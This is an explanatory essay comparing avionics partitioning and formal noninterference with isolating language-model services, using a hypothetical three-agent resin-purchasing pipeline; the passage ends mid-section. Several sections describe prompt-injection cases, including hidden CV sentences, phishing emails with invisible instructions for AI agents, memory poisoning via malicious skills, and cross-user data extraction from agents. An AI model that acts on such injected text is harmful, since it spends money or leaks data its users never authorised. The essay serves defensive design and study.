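# Resource isolation and semantic isolation between AI services

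## Aircraft partitions and AI services

Partitioning lets several programs run on one computer without a fault in one disturbing the others. Aircraft makers came to rely on it in the 1990s, when they began moving functions that had each had their own computer onto shared machines. People who build AI systems are now in a comparable position, because many of their products consist of several specialized AI components that run on common hardware and send each other messages. The aircraft industry knows how to provide resource isolation, which guarantees that one component cannot affect another through shared memory, time or devices, and engineers can apply much the same methods to AI components. It is much less clear that anyone can provide semantic isolation, which would guarantee that a mistake or a lie in one component's messages does not spread to the components that read them.

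### Why aircraft came to share computers

Airliners with digital flight control traditionally had a federated architecture. The autopilot, the autothrottle that sets engine thrust, the flight management system, and the yaw damper that stops the nose swinging from side to side each ran on a separate computer system, and these systems exchanged little beyond sensor readings and control data. Rushby, in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a study for NASA and the US aviation regulator, says a great advantage of this architecture is that it inherently contains faults. A bug in the yaw damper's software tends to stay in the yaw damper's computer because the other functions share almost nothing with it. Where functions do exchange data, designers can make the receiver detect and tolerate an erratic source.

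Giving each function its own computers required a lot of hardware. Functions that matter to flight must keep working when parts fail, so builders install several copies of each computer, typically four or more for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. Rushby puts the total at up to 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner. Each one adds to the aircraft's purchase cost, weight, power use, cooling needs and maintenance. The copies add little flexibility because each serves only one function, so a single failed processor may ground the aircraft even though dozens of others still work.

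Separation also harmed safety. The autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls pitch, but a change in either affects the other, and no higher function coordinated the two. The systems repeatedly disrupted each other, especially in turbulence, and manufacturers added special modes to reduce the problem. Rushby attributes much of pilots' confusion over autopilot modes, a factor in numerous fatal crashes, to this artificial division of the work.

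The alternative, integrated modular avionics (IMA), puts several functions on one shared computer system with spare copies of its parts. In Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007), Boeing said the approach took 2,000 pounds off the avionics of its 787 compared with similar earlier aircraft, and that the central computing system replaced more than 100 separate units. Airbus said it had halved the number of different processor units on the A380, whose shared computers host 22 software functions. A Honeywell manager told the magazine that he regarded the Boeing 777's information system as the first real IMA in commercial aviation. These are sellers' claims, and the 787 had not yet flown, but the industry did adopt IMA. *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a later draft circular from the US regulator, the FAA, describes two decades of rapid expansion.

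### What sharing put at risk

A faulty function on a shared computer can hog the processor or the communication line and leave the other functions waiting. It can also write over their memory or send commands to motors and valves that they control. The other functions can do very little about this, because the damage is to the machine they run on. According to Rushby, the Soviet spacecraft Phobos I was lost after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

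Stopping a fault from spreading between flight functions matters even when the original fault is already serious. Regulators accept that single functions will sometimes fail, but they ask for evidence that failures which would be catastrophic in combination are independent of each other. An autothrottle fault, for example, is serious but survivable as long as the automatic landing function does not fail at the same time. If the first fault can cause the second, the safety case no longer holds. Developers also have to test any minor function that can bring down a vital one to the vital function's standard, which removes much of the saving from shared hardware.

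Partitioning uses software and hardware to restore the isolation that separate computers used to provide. A partition is a protected share of a computer's memory, processor time and devices, given to one function. A small trusted program, the partitioning kernel, sets up the partitions and controls every access and message between them. In a common design, a hardware unit in the processor checks each memory address a program uses against a table that only the kernel can change. The kernel also gives each partition its turn on the processor, saving the state of one before it starts the next. With a minimal kernel, isolation depends on that kernel and the hardware under it. Designers could instead build partitions on top of a full operating system, but their isolation would then depend on much more code.

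The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the purpose of partitioning as "to ensure that only intended coupling occurs". Under its guidance, *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), functions on a shared platform should be as isolated as they would be in the older federated architecture. Partitions must still allow intended coupling, because aircraft functions have to exchange data. EASA also lists a separate concern, that several identical modules may all contain the same design error and can therefore go wrong together without anything passing between them.

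### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday English treats as near synonyms. The distinction helps in working out where a boundary might interrupt a chain of events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the definitions in general use. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

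In a memory overflow like the one on the spacecraft, the fault might be a missing length check, which has no effect until someone types too much. The error is the wrong value this leaves in the flight controller's memory. The failure occurs when the controller acts on that value and issues a bad command. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program replaces the bad value before anything reads it.

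Faults can also come from outside a system. Avižienis and colleagues say that an external fault does harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal weakness that lets the fault in. When one component delivers a wrong result to another, the first has failed and the second faces an external fault. Whether that fault harms the second component depends partly on the second component's own vulnerabilities.

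### AI services and how they communicate

An AI service is a bounded AI component that performs one kind of task and exchanges messages with other components. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of a growing collection of such services, some of which develop new services, with no need for a single general agent. A translation service, for example, takes text in one language and returns it in another, which completes the task. It may need to know a great deal about the world to do this narrow job.

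Most AI services discussed here run on a language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The context window is the text the model can take into account as it does this. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents the model has to read, messages from other services and whatever the model has written so far. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. Two services have separate context windows even when they run on the same model, so a message from one influences the other by entering its window.

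A model produces only text. To act on the world, it writes a tool call, which gives the name of an action and its details in an agreed format, such as "place order" with a supplier, a quantity and a price. Ordinary software outside the model reads the call, carries out the action and puts the result into the model's context window. Services may also share a memory store, a database where one service leaves notes that another can load into its own window even weeks later. The store can therefore spread false information as well as useful notes. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, including by poisoning their memory.

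Prompt injection is text in material an AI system processes that leads the system to do something its user did not authorise. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve the CV for interview. The trick can work because a model receives "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", as Rijo (2026) puts it in *Explaining prompt injection*, and nothing in that sequence marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which come from an outside document. A conventional database program, by contrast, can be built to keep commands and data separate.

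Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers will ever remove this weakness completely. Developers can train a model to prioritize genuine instructions or label untrusted passages for it, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The agency prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. On this view, developers should pay as much attention to the service's powers as to the wording of the attack.

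### The Reader, the Analyst and the Buyer

Four things go wrong when a hypothetical firm that moulds electrical plugs uses three AI services to buy flame-retardant plastic resin. The Reader opens emails from suppliers and writes a short summary of each offer. The Analyst compares the summaries and recommends one offer. The Buyer, the only service that can spend money, places the recommended order through a tool call. All three run on the same hardware, draw on one computing budget and share a memory store for notes about suppliers.

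- Fault A: The Reader falls into a loop over a malformed email and uses up the computing budget of all three services.
- Fault B: The Reader reports a price per pound as a price per kilogram.
- Fault C: A supplier's email falsely says that the firm's finance department has approved the order.
- Fault D: All three services hold the same false belief about what the fire-safety standard for plugs requires.

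Any avionics engineer would recognise Fault A, in which one function monopolises the shared processor. This causes damage whether or not the Reader ever sends a message.

Fault B does its damage through a message that looks normal. Suppose the supplier asks $4.00 per pound, which is about $8.82 per kilogram, and the Reader writes "$4.00 per kilogram". A rival offers the resin at $6.00 per kilogram. The Analyst compares the two numbers and recommends the first supplier, whose price is actually nearly 50% higher. The Reader's summary is in the right format and reaches the right recipient on time. The wrong unit is a semantic fault, an error in the message's content.

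With fault C, the Reader may have made no mistake, since an accurate summary of the email would include the claim about finance. A false statement in the email is enough, without any command, if the Buyer treats it as permission. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found messages designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a case closer to the Buyer's. On 22 October 2026, the firm Sublime Security observed a campaign of false invoices for about $88,000, aimed mostly at financial controllers. The senders posed as the target company's founders or chief executives and made up earlier replies so that the payment seemed to be under discussion already. They also hid instructions for email-reading AI agents in white, one-pixel type. Trent's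 account shows that attackers are trying this, but not how often an agent pays.

Fault D resembles the design error shared by identical aircraft modules. The services might have picked up the belief from the same training data rather than from each other. If so, a service asked to check another's work would probably agree with it.

Aircraft partitioning was not designed to prevent all of these problems. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) describes two ways a faulty component can still harm a healthy one once partitioning is in place, by supplying faulty data or by doing its own job incorrectly. Avionics designers rely on the receiving component to handle both cases. For example, the software for a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, may use readings from the engine controller, but it checks that they are intact and recent and does something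 safe if they are not. A paragraph of English is harder for the Analyst to check, and the Buyer can hardly tell from the words "finance has approved this" whether finance has approved it.

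## What resource isolation guarantees

Engineers judge a shared computer against a system in which nothing is shared, a benchmark Rushby calls the Gold Standard for partitioning. A partitioned system should confine faults as effectively as an idealised system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions. The standard covers only the extra danger that comes from sharing. It excludes hardware breakdowns because a function with its own processor would also stop if that processor broke.

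Nobody can test software on an idealised system, so Rushby adds an alternative version, which he credits to engineers at the avionics maker Collins. Under this version, the behaviour and performance of software in one partition "must be unaffected by the software in other partitions". A development team can then test its function on the real machine while the other partitions are empty or contain stubs that supply dummy data, and expect the function to run the same way when those partitions contain real and possibly faulty software.

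A neighbour obviously affects any function that uses its data, so Rushby concedes that "unaffected" must be qualified to allow the effects of intended communication and exclude all others. Whether an effect violates the qualified standard depends on its route. A stray write into another partition's memory violates it, but a wrong number in an authorised message does not. The original Gold Standard has the same limit, since a dedicated line would deliver a wrong price as reliably as a right one.

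### Partitioning memory, time and devices

Rushby divides the task into spatial and temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot change another partition's programs or private data, or command its private devices. Temporal partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources, including how fast, frequent and punctual that service is.

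The memory management unit (MMU) is the hardware that checks memory addresses. Only the kernel can change the MMU's tables, because changing them requires the processor's supervisor mode and ordinary programs run in user mode. The kernel sets up the tables so that no two partitions can write to the same memory, and the MMU blocks stray writes. To let one partition send data to another, the kernel can create a buffer that the sender can write to and the receiver can only read. Each sender-receiver pair needs its own buffer, because if A and B both wrote to a single inbox belonging to C, A could overwrite B's messages.

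Programs also keep working values in registers, small stores inside the processor that all partitions use in turn. When a partition's turn ends, the kernel copies the registers into memory reserved for that partition and loads the next partition's saved values. The next program resumes where it stopped and can tell that it was interrupted only by checking the clock. Some designs save effort by restarting each partition from a fixed point at every turn. Rushby would let partitions in such a design share scratch memory that still holds a neighbour's old values, as long as healthy software never relies on them. A security engineer would object that the next program could read those values. AI services often handle confidential documents, so for them the security engineer's objection seems the stronger consideration.

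The kernel divides time by setting a timer before it hands over the processor and taking control back when the timer runs out, whether or not the program has finished. Under a static schedule, the designers fix the order and length of the turns in advance, giving a partition 20 milliseconds in every 100, for example. A timer alone is not enough. A partition that overruns may be holding a shared device, which may be in an unusable state when the kernel seizes it. Signals from devices can also interrupt whichever partition is running and use up some of its time, so a strict design holds each signal until the turn of the partition it concerns. A partition that needs something from another must leave a request in a buffer and carry on, rather than call the other partition and wait, because a faulty partition might never reply.

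Designers can instead schedule work as it arrives and give each partition a quota. This is more flexible. If the kernel counts the time each switch takes against the quota of the partition that caused it, a faulty partition cannot exceed its quota by making many tiny requests. Quotas guarantee that a partition gets enough time, but it is harder to guarantee that the time comes when the partition needs it.

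Software commands most devices by writing to special memory addresses, so the MMU can also reserve a device for one partition. If several partitions need a device that accepts commands, Rushby recommends that a separate partition manage it. He cites the Clementine spacecraft, which was lost after a software fault sent garbage data over an unguarded line and a device interpreted the data as a command to fire all the thrusters. Some devices also use direct memory access (DMA), moving data in and out of memory themselves, and may bypass the MMU. Designers have to restrict the addresses such a device can reach, if necessary by cutting or hard-wiring some of its address lines.

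### Noninterference

Noninterference is a mathematical counterpart to "unaffected" in computer science. It means that nothing one component does changes what another can observe, except over permitted channels, the communication paths that the system's design allows. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer first defined it in 1982, for systems that keep secrets, without the exception for permitted channels.

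Their definition treats the computer as a machine that starts in a state s₀ and changes state with each action. Let α be any sequence of actions by all the partitions, and let run(s₀, α) be the state the machine reaches after it. To purge α for partition B, delete every action by a partition that must not affect B, and write α/B for what is left. Noninterference holds for B if, for every sequence α and every action b that B can take next,

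output(run(s₀, α), b) = output(run(s₀, α/B), b).

In other words, B gets the same result whether or not the other partitions did anything.

Suppose the Reader and the Analyst, two of the resin buyer's services, run in two partitions with no channel between them but share a disk that rejects duplicate file names. The Reader creates a file called "offers". The Analyst then tries to create a file with the same name and gets an error. Purging the sequence for the Analyst deletes the Reader's action, and the Analyst's attempt succeeds. The two outputs differ, so noninterference fails, although neither service has touched the other's files. Rushby uses a file system like this to show that rules about who may read or write each file can leave a path open. Giving each service its own set of names, and stopping it from using any other service's names, closes this path.

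Because nobody can check every possible sequence of actions one at a time, provers define each partition's view, roughly the part of the machine's state that can influence it, and check three conditions on single steps. First, if two states look the same to B, any action by B must give the same output in both. Second, if the same action occurs in both states, they must still look the same to B afterward. Third, an action by a partition that must not affect B must leave B's view unchanged. Together these conditions imply noninterference for sequences of any length.

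The original definition is too strict for services that have to cooperate. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, rejected it for aircraft for this reason. His own model, which covers memory but not time, allows a shared computer to produce only behaviour that separate computers could also produce. Another solution, intransitive noninterference, keeps the equation but changes the purge. The designer names each channel as a separate component. Here the Reader may affect a buffer and the buffer may affect the Analyst, but the Reader may not affect the Analyst directly. The purge now deletes an action by the Reader only if no action by the buffer comes after it.

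Take the following four steps:

1. The Reader stores the price 4.00 in its private memory.
2. The buffer copies the Reader's stored price.
3. The Reader stores 9.99 in its private memory.
4. The Analyst reads the buffer.

The Analyst reads 4.00. The new purge deletes only step 3, and the Analyst still reads 4.00, so the equation holds for this sequence. The original purge would also have deleted step 1, leaving the buffer with nothing to copy, so this sound system would have failed the test. If a bug let step 3 write 9.99 directly into the buffer, the Analyst would read 9.99 in the full sequence but 4.00 in the purged one, and the system would fail the new test.

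Noninterference does not detect fault B, the mistaken unit. The supplier's $4.00 was a price per pound, so the Reader should have stored 8.82, the price per kilogram. The equation holds with either number in step 1, because the purge keeps that step. Noninterference compares a run with the same run with some actions removed. Neither run contains the supplier's real price, so a proof of noninterference cannot show that the Analyst received it.

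Rushby had reservations about using noninterference for aircraft. He found the extra component artificial, and thought that security models describe whether information can flow from A to B but not how the flow can affect B. He also reported that, for systems whose parts run at the same time, some versions of the property can hold for two systems separately but fail when the systems are combined. Anyone who connects two proved systems may therefore need a new proof for the whole.

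### What the seL4 proofs establish

The seL4 microkernel shows how much of this people can prove about working code. A microkernel does little beyond isolating programs and passing messages between them. Heiser (2020), whose group developed seL4, reports in *The seL4 Microkernel* that it has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with some 20 million in the Linux kernel. In 2009, seL4 became the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its source code is correct.

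The developers wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel may do and proved that the C code never does anything else. Because a compiler could introduce errors, an automatic tool checks that the compiled program is a faithful translation of that code. Further proofs show that if the kernel follows the specification and the system is configured correctly, no program can read or infer data without permission to read it (confidentiality), change data without permission to write it (integrity), or prevent another program's authorised use of resources (availability).

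For confidentiality, the developers proved a form of intransitive noninterference, the definition used in the four-step example. Slides by NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where much of the work was done, list the restrictions on the original theorem. DMA had to be off, devices could not send interrupts, and nobody could change the channels between partitions while the system ran. An aircraft supplier could probably accept fixed channels, but they would be more of a burden for a firm whose AI services are meant to find new partners as they work.

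According to Heiser, the proofs assume that the hardware behaves as expected, that the specification means what its authors think it means, and that the program that checks the proofs is sound. He worries least about the proof checker, because its core is small and has checked many other proofs. The proofs also cover some processor types more fully than others. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which already had proofs of correctness and integrity.

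Information can still leak between partitions through timing. If the Reader fills the processor's cache, a small fast store for recently used data, the Analyst's next memory accesses take longer. A program in the Analyst's partition could measure the delay and learn something about what the Reader was doing. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the confidentiality proof does not cover such timing channels, because it holds only for the channels included in its model of the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, has evaluated ways to close timing channels and is working towards proofs.

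Aircraft engineers object to timing channels even when nobody is using them to spy. Rushby argues that a timing channel shows that one partition can alter another's timing, which already violates temporal partitioning. Security engineers often add random delays to make the channel too noisy to use, but he points out that this makes the problem worse for aircraft because timing becomes less predictable.

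A second gap concerns processors with several cores. Partitions that take turns on one core don't use it simultaneously, but partitions on different cores can compete for memory at the same time. The proofs that the seL4 Foundation listed in 2024 covered only a single core, and a verified multicore version was still on its roadmap.

The standard proofs of integrity and availability for the seL4 kernel do not show that programs run on time. Its developers designed a separate configuration, called MCS, to guarantee programs shares of processor time. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, reports that the correctness proof for MCS is complete on 64-bit RISC-V processors and still under way on 64-bit Arm. Even for seL4, the best-verified kernel, the evidence for isolation in space is considerably stronger than the evidence for isolation in time.

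### Putting AI services in partitions

A kernel treats a language model like any other program, so operators can isolate it with ordinary tools. A virtual machine gives a service what looks like its own complete computer, and a sandbox limits a program to listed files and network addresses. But a model works from its context window, where a service can still mix a stranger's text with its user's instructions even if its virtual machine is perfectly sealed. The nearest equivalent of private memory is therefore a separate context for each task or source.

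This part was missing from the four popular open-source AI agents that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined in May 2026. The agents run on a user's own machine and accept add-on "skills" written by strangers. The researchers tried 16 attacks, restoring a clean copy of the machine before each run, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table gives the results for the attacks that applied to each agent.

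| Agent | Design | Successful attacks across users, skills and memory | Successful attacks on targets a sandbox should protect | All successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Full-featured original | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Security-focused rewrite | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Minimal code | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 16 |

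NemoClaw's sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on files, settings and credentials that had succeeded against OpenClaw, but every attack across users, skills and memory still worked. All four agents let one user extract another's data. Pirch and colleagues also found that tools called one after another shared a single context, so one tool's output could influence the next. They concluded that "no deliberate isolation policy is implemented in the studied agents". Agents sometimes accidentally dropped old output when they summarised a long context.

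They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, and explicit inputs and outputs. Their tests mostly used recommended default settings, so a careful expert might get better results. They also left out coding agents and hosted services, which usually run under tighter control. *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026) applies the comparison with operating systems to five widely used agents and also concludes that some of the necessary protection has not been built.

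*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) is a working design that keeps contexts separate by giving each third-party app its own process, memory and language model instance. Apps can communicate only through a central hub. The part of the hub that routes messages is ordinary software with no language model, so it cannot follow instructions in injected text. If an email app needs a file from a cloud drive, it requests that kind of help from the hub. The hub replies with the format for requests and answers, then relays both with the user's permission. It drops malformed messages.

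For about three-quarters of test queries, the extra steps made IsolateGPT less than 30% slower than a version without isolation, and it completed the tasks about equally well. In slides for a security conference, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2025) reported that attempts to take over another tool succeeded 23.2% of the time without protection and between 0 and 5.6% with it. For attempts to steal a tool's data, the rate fell from 34.4% to between 0 and 15.2%. The system displayed a permission warning for every potential attack, so the 0% rates presumably depend on users refusing permission when warned.

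The system needs those users because isolation does not restrict the content of permitted messages. According to the slides, even with the hub in control of all exchanges, "prompt injection messages may still be exchanged". Software can check that a value is a date or a whole number. Wu and colleagues knew of no foolproof automatic check for free text and asked the user to screen it, with a warning if the request did not match the hub's own plan. They also did not try to protect an app from the material it reads. A malicious email may still take over the email app, and the design aims only to stop the attack from spreading to other apps.

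Separate credentials limit what a hijacked service can do by itself. In seL4, a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and the permitted actions. A capability can also point to a monitor that checks each request before passing it on. The resin buyer's firm could give only the Buyer a capability for placing orders, through a monitor that rejects any order above a set amount. If a supplier's email then hijacked the Reader, the supplier could not place orders directly. It would have to make the Reader write a summary that misleads the Analyst and, through it, the Buyer, which is authorized to place orders.

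### What the services still share

Services with separate virtual machines, contexts and credentials can still share hardware and caches. Most AI services run their models on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, and a provider often processes requests from several services in one batch. Many long requests from the Reader can then delay the Buyer. Providers also cache intermediate results and reuse them for prompts that begin with the same text. This saves work but creates a timing channel, because an unusually fast reply may reveal that somebody else recently sent that text. Separate caches would close this channel, but the provider would have to repeat the work.

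A shared memory store is a communication path even if its designers don't list it as one. In three of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, a malicious skill could write directly into the agent's memory; the attack did not apply to the fourth. Operators can give each service its own section of the store and specify who may read it. But supplier notes that all three of the firm's services are supposed to read will remain a permitted channel, and a false note will reach all three.

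A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually do not change while it runs, so one service cannot harm another by altering them. Services with the same weights may still make the same mistakes.

### Stopping the Reader's loop

Fault A, the Reader's loop over a malformed email, is a failure of temporal partitioning, and known methods can keep it from using up resources the other two services need. The firm gives each service a separate allowance of tokens, accelerator time and tool calls. Software outside the models measures what the Reader uses and cuts it off at the limit. Buying resin involves no millisecond deadlines, so quotas are enough. Fixed time slots would leave expensive accelerators idle for no benefit.

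The limits must cover every resource the services share. If all three use one account with an outside model provider, the Reader can exhaust that account's allowance from inside its own virtual machine. It might also send the Analyst the same summary a thousand times and make the Analyst waste its own budget reading them. Rushby recommends fixed quotas on requests between partitions for much the same reason, and the firm should cap the number of messages the Reader can send.

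With these limits in place, the Analyst and the Buyer keep running, but the Reader is still stuck. If the Reader's summary doesn't arrive in time, the Analyst must report that it is missing. Otherwise the Analyst will compare only the offers it has, and the firm may never consider the supplier whose email caused the loop.

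## Three definitions of semantic isolation

A token limit keeps the Reader's loop from starving the Analyst and the Buyer, but it can't stop the Reader from sending them a wrong price. Designers of safety-critical networks treat these as separate problems. Fault containment means keeping a fault's direct effect inside the unit where it occurred, and error containment means keeping the wrong data it produces from spreading to other units. Partitions contain faults, but they aren't enough to contain errors, because wrong data usually leaves a unit in an ordinary message.

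### Containing a fault and containing an error

*The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) applies this distinction to networks of computers in cars and aircraft. It divides a network into fault-containment regions. The parts of a region share some resource, such as a power supply or a clock, so one fault can affect them all. Designers assume that separate regions fail independently. According to Kopetz, this assumption can be wrong because regions are poorly isolated, or because a faulty region sends an erroneous message to a healthy one.

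Fault B, the mistaken unit, spreads through messages, so even a perfect partition around the Reader would not stop it. Something has to detect an error like this before it can be contained. Kopetz requires the detector to be in a different region from the component it checks, since one fault could otherwise disable both. The firm therefore gains little assurance by asking the Reader to check its own summary.

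### Timing failures and value failures

A message can fail by arriving at the wrong time or by containing the wrong value. *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 2001) describes how predictable a network is, in both time and value, for the applications that depend on it.

Bus guardians stop computers from sending at the wrong time. Designers give each computer fixed time slots for using the bus, the communication line that the computers share. A guardian is a separate device that monitors one or more of the computers. Kopetz and Bauer explain in *The Time-Triggered Architecture* that if a computer tries to send outside its slots, the guardian cuts off its path to the line. A faulty computer therefore can't block the others by sending continuously.

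Researchers tested this by deliberately causing faults. Kopetz reports that without any detector, there was roughly one badly timed transmission for every 50 failures in which a computer fell silent. Guardians placed beside each computer reduced this to about one in 1,000. With independent guardians at the centre of the network, the researchers had not yet seen any badly timed transmissions.

A guardian can do all this without interpreting any message, because it needs only a clock and a schedule to detect that a message is early or late. It can't detect a wrong value this way. Suppose an airspeed sensor reports 150 knots, in its proper slot, while the aircraft is flying at 250. To block that message, the guardian would need its own measurement of the airspeed. A checksum, which is a short code calculated from the data, lets the receiver detect damage in transit. But here the sender calculates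 the checksum from the wrong value, so the two match. Rushby adds that fixed slots prevent a faulty computer from posing as another, because the time of a message identifies its sender. But identifying the sensor that sent "150 knots" doesn't show that the number is wrong.

Kopetz and Bauer handle wrong values by running the same calculation on three computers and having each receiver take the majority result. The voting software can do this without interpreting the numbers, provided that working computers produce matching outputs. Language models often word the same facts differently, so three correct summaries might not produce a majority in a simple vote.

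Receivers can also disagree about a single message. In an example from Kopetz, a computer sends a braking command with a signal slightly outside its specification. The two left brakes accept the command, the two right brakes reject it, and the car turns. A central guardian can prevent this by reshaping the signal so that all the receivers get the same one. Messages in English can be borderline too. The Analyst might take "approved subject to final quote" as an approval while the Buyer does not, and nobody can make that sentence unambiguous without deciding what it means.

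On 7 October 2008, wrong data made a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitch nose down off Western Australia, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces the accident to one of the aircraft's three air data units; the other two were working normally. The faulty unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another, and it sent the result as valid data. One of the affected measurements was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which can stall the aircraft if it gets too large. The flight control computers normally averaged two of the three readings. When one of those two jumped, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third. At that moment,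 one of the pair was a second false spike. ATSB reports that in the manufacturer's reconstruction, the computers averaged a false 50.6° with a correct 2.3°, got about 26°, and moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down.

### Honest error, manipulation and shared misconception

The mislabelled reading on the A330 resembles fault B, in which the Reader attaches the wrong unit to a real price. Both are honest errors, because nobody intended the receiver to get a wrong value. Honest errors can be frequent, but nobody aims them at the weakest check, so developers can estimate from past cases how often they will occur and how many a given check will catch.

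Fault C is manipulation. The supplier writes "finance has approved the order" to influence what the Buyer does. A manipulator can keep trying new wording until something works, so a check's success rate on ordinary emails is a poor predictor of how well it will perform against manipulation. Manipulation can also happen when every service works correctly, because an accurate summary passes on the manipulative sentence.

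The Buyer may not be able to tell from the words alone which kind of fault they contain. The same sentence would be an honest error if a clerk at the supplier believed that finance had approved the order.

Fault D, the false belief about the fire-safety standard, is a shared misconception. It is a common-cause fault, meaning that several components have it because they share an origin, not because one passed it to another. Cutting every connection between the services would not remove it. Honest errors and manipulation do travel in messages, and the next section describes experiments that measure how far they spread between AI services.

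### Three possible guarantees

A promise that semantic faults will not spread could mean at least three things. Suppose a sender can message a receiver over a permitted channel, and everything else about the receiver's situation stays constant. Let P(a | m) be the probability of an outcome a, such as "the Buyer places the order", after the receiver gets message m. The definitions use probabilities because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

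- No influence: the content of the message makes no difference. For every outcome a and any two messages m and m′ that the sender could send, P(a | m) = P(a | m′).
- Bounded influence: the content can make a difference only up to a fixed limit ε. For every a, m and m′, the difference between P(a | m) and P(a | m′) is at most ε.
- No harmful influence: the content can make any amount of difference, but a semantic fault must never turn an outcome that a specification accepts into one that it rejects.

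The definition of no harmful influence compares the actual outcome with what would have happened without the fault. With a correct summary, the Analyst would have recommended the rival's cheaper resin. Fault B is therefore harmful if the specification requires the Analyst to choose the cheaper of two suitable offers.

Four hard cases bring out the differences between these guarantees:

- Identical approvals: The Buyer receives the sentence "Finance has approved this order" on both Monday and Tuesday. It is true on Monday and false on Tuesday.
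- A stranger's warning: An unknown sender writes that a batch of resin failed its fire test, and the sender is right.
- A misleading truth: A supplier writes that its resin passed a flame test. It does not mention that the test pieces were twice as thick as the firm's plugs, or that thinner pieces failed.
- An idle falsehood: A supplier says it opened in 1985. It actually opened in 2005, but the firm doesn't consider a supplier's age when it chooses.

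| Case | No influence | Bounded influence | No harmful influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical approvals | Neither has any effect | Both have the same limited effect | The false one must not release an order |
| A stranger's warning | It has no effect | It has a limited effect | It may stop the purchase |
| A misleading truth | It has no effect | It has a limited effect | It must not lead to an unsafe purchase |
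| An idle falsehood | The Analyst may not even repeat it | The Analyst may repeat it, within the limit | The Analyst may repeat it |

### No influence rules out cooperation

Of the three guarantees, no influence is the easiest to enforce. It resembles noninterference between two partitions with no permitted channel, and a kernel can provide it by delivering no messages. But the resin buyer's services exist to influence each other. An offer is useful to the Analyst only if its price can change the recommendation. Preventing false approvals from influencing the Buyer this way would also block true ones, so the Buyer would have to place every order or none. The firm also couldn't act on the stranger's warning, and would buy resin that had failed its fire test.

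The guarantee still makes sense for services that have no reason to interact. If the firm also used an AI service to screen job applications, nothing an applicant wrote should affect what the Buyer pays for resin.

### A small influence can do great damage

Bounded influence is a poor compromise because a limit low enough to stop most false approvals also stops most genuine ones. Suppose the Buyer never places an order without an approval, and the firm sets the limit, ε, at 1%. A false approval can then release an order at most 1% of the time. But a genuine approval in the same words can't succeed any more often, so the Buyer would fail to place at least 99% of the orders that finance wanted. To make the Buyer useful, the firm would have to raise the limit to nearly 100%, which would give almost no protection.

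Designers can measure influence in other ways, such as counting the different messages a sender can choose from (calculated later for restricted message formats). A Reader that can send only "yes" or "no" cannot pass on a page of injected instructions. But limiting the amount of influence does not limit the size of the loss, or vice versa. A single "yes" could release a payment of $2 million, and a misplaced decimal point, though a small change to a message, can multiply an order by ten.

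The A330's computers also limited the influence of each sensor. They halved an error of about 48° by averaging two readings, but the remaining 24° was more than enough to trigger the nose-down command.

A limit also weakens true messages as much as false ones. The stranger's warning ought to stop the purchase, but if the firm allows strangers only a little influence, it probably won't. The firm could instead let outsiders stop orders but not start them. A dishonest rival could then delay orders with false warnings, but the firm might accept these delays because a late delivery usually costs less than a fire. This rule seems sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which outcomes are worse, and a limit on the amount of influence does not supply that judgement.

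### No harmful influence needs a standard of harm

The definition "no harmful influence" is closest to what the firm wants, since it lets the services use each other's work. It is also much harder to state precisely, and harder to achieve.

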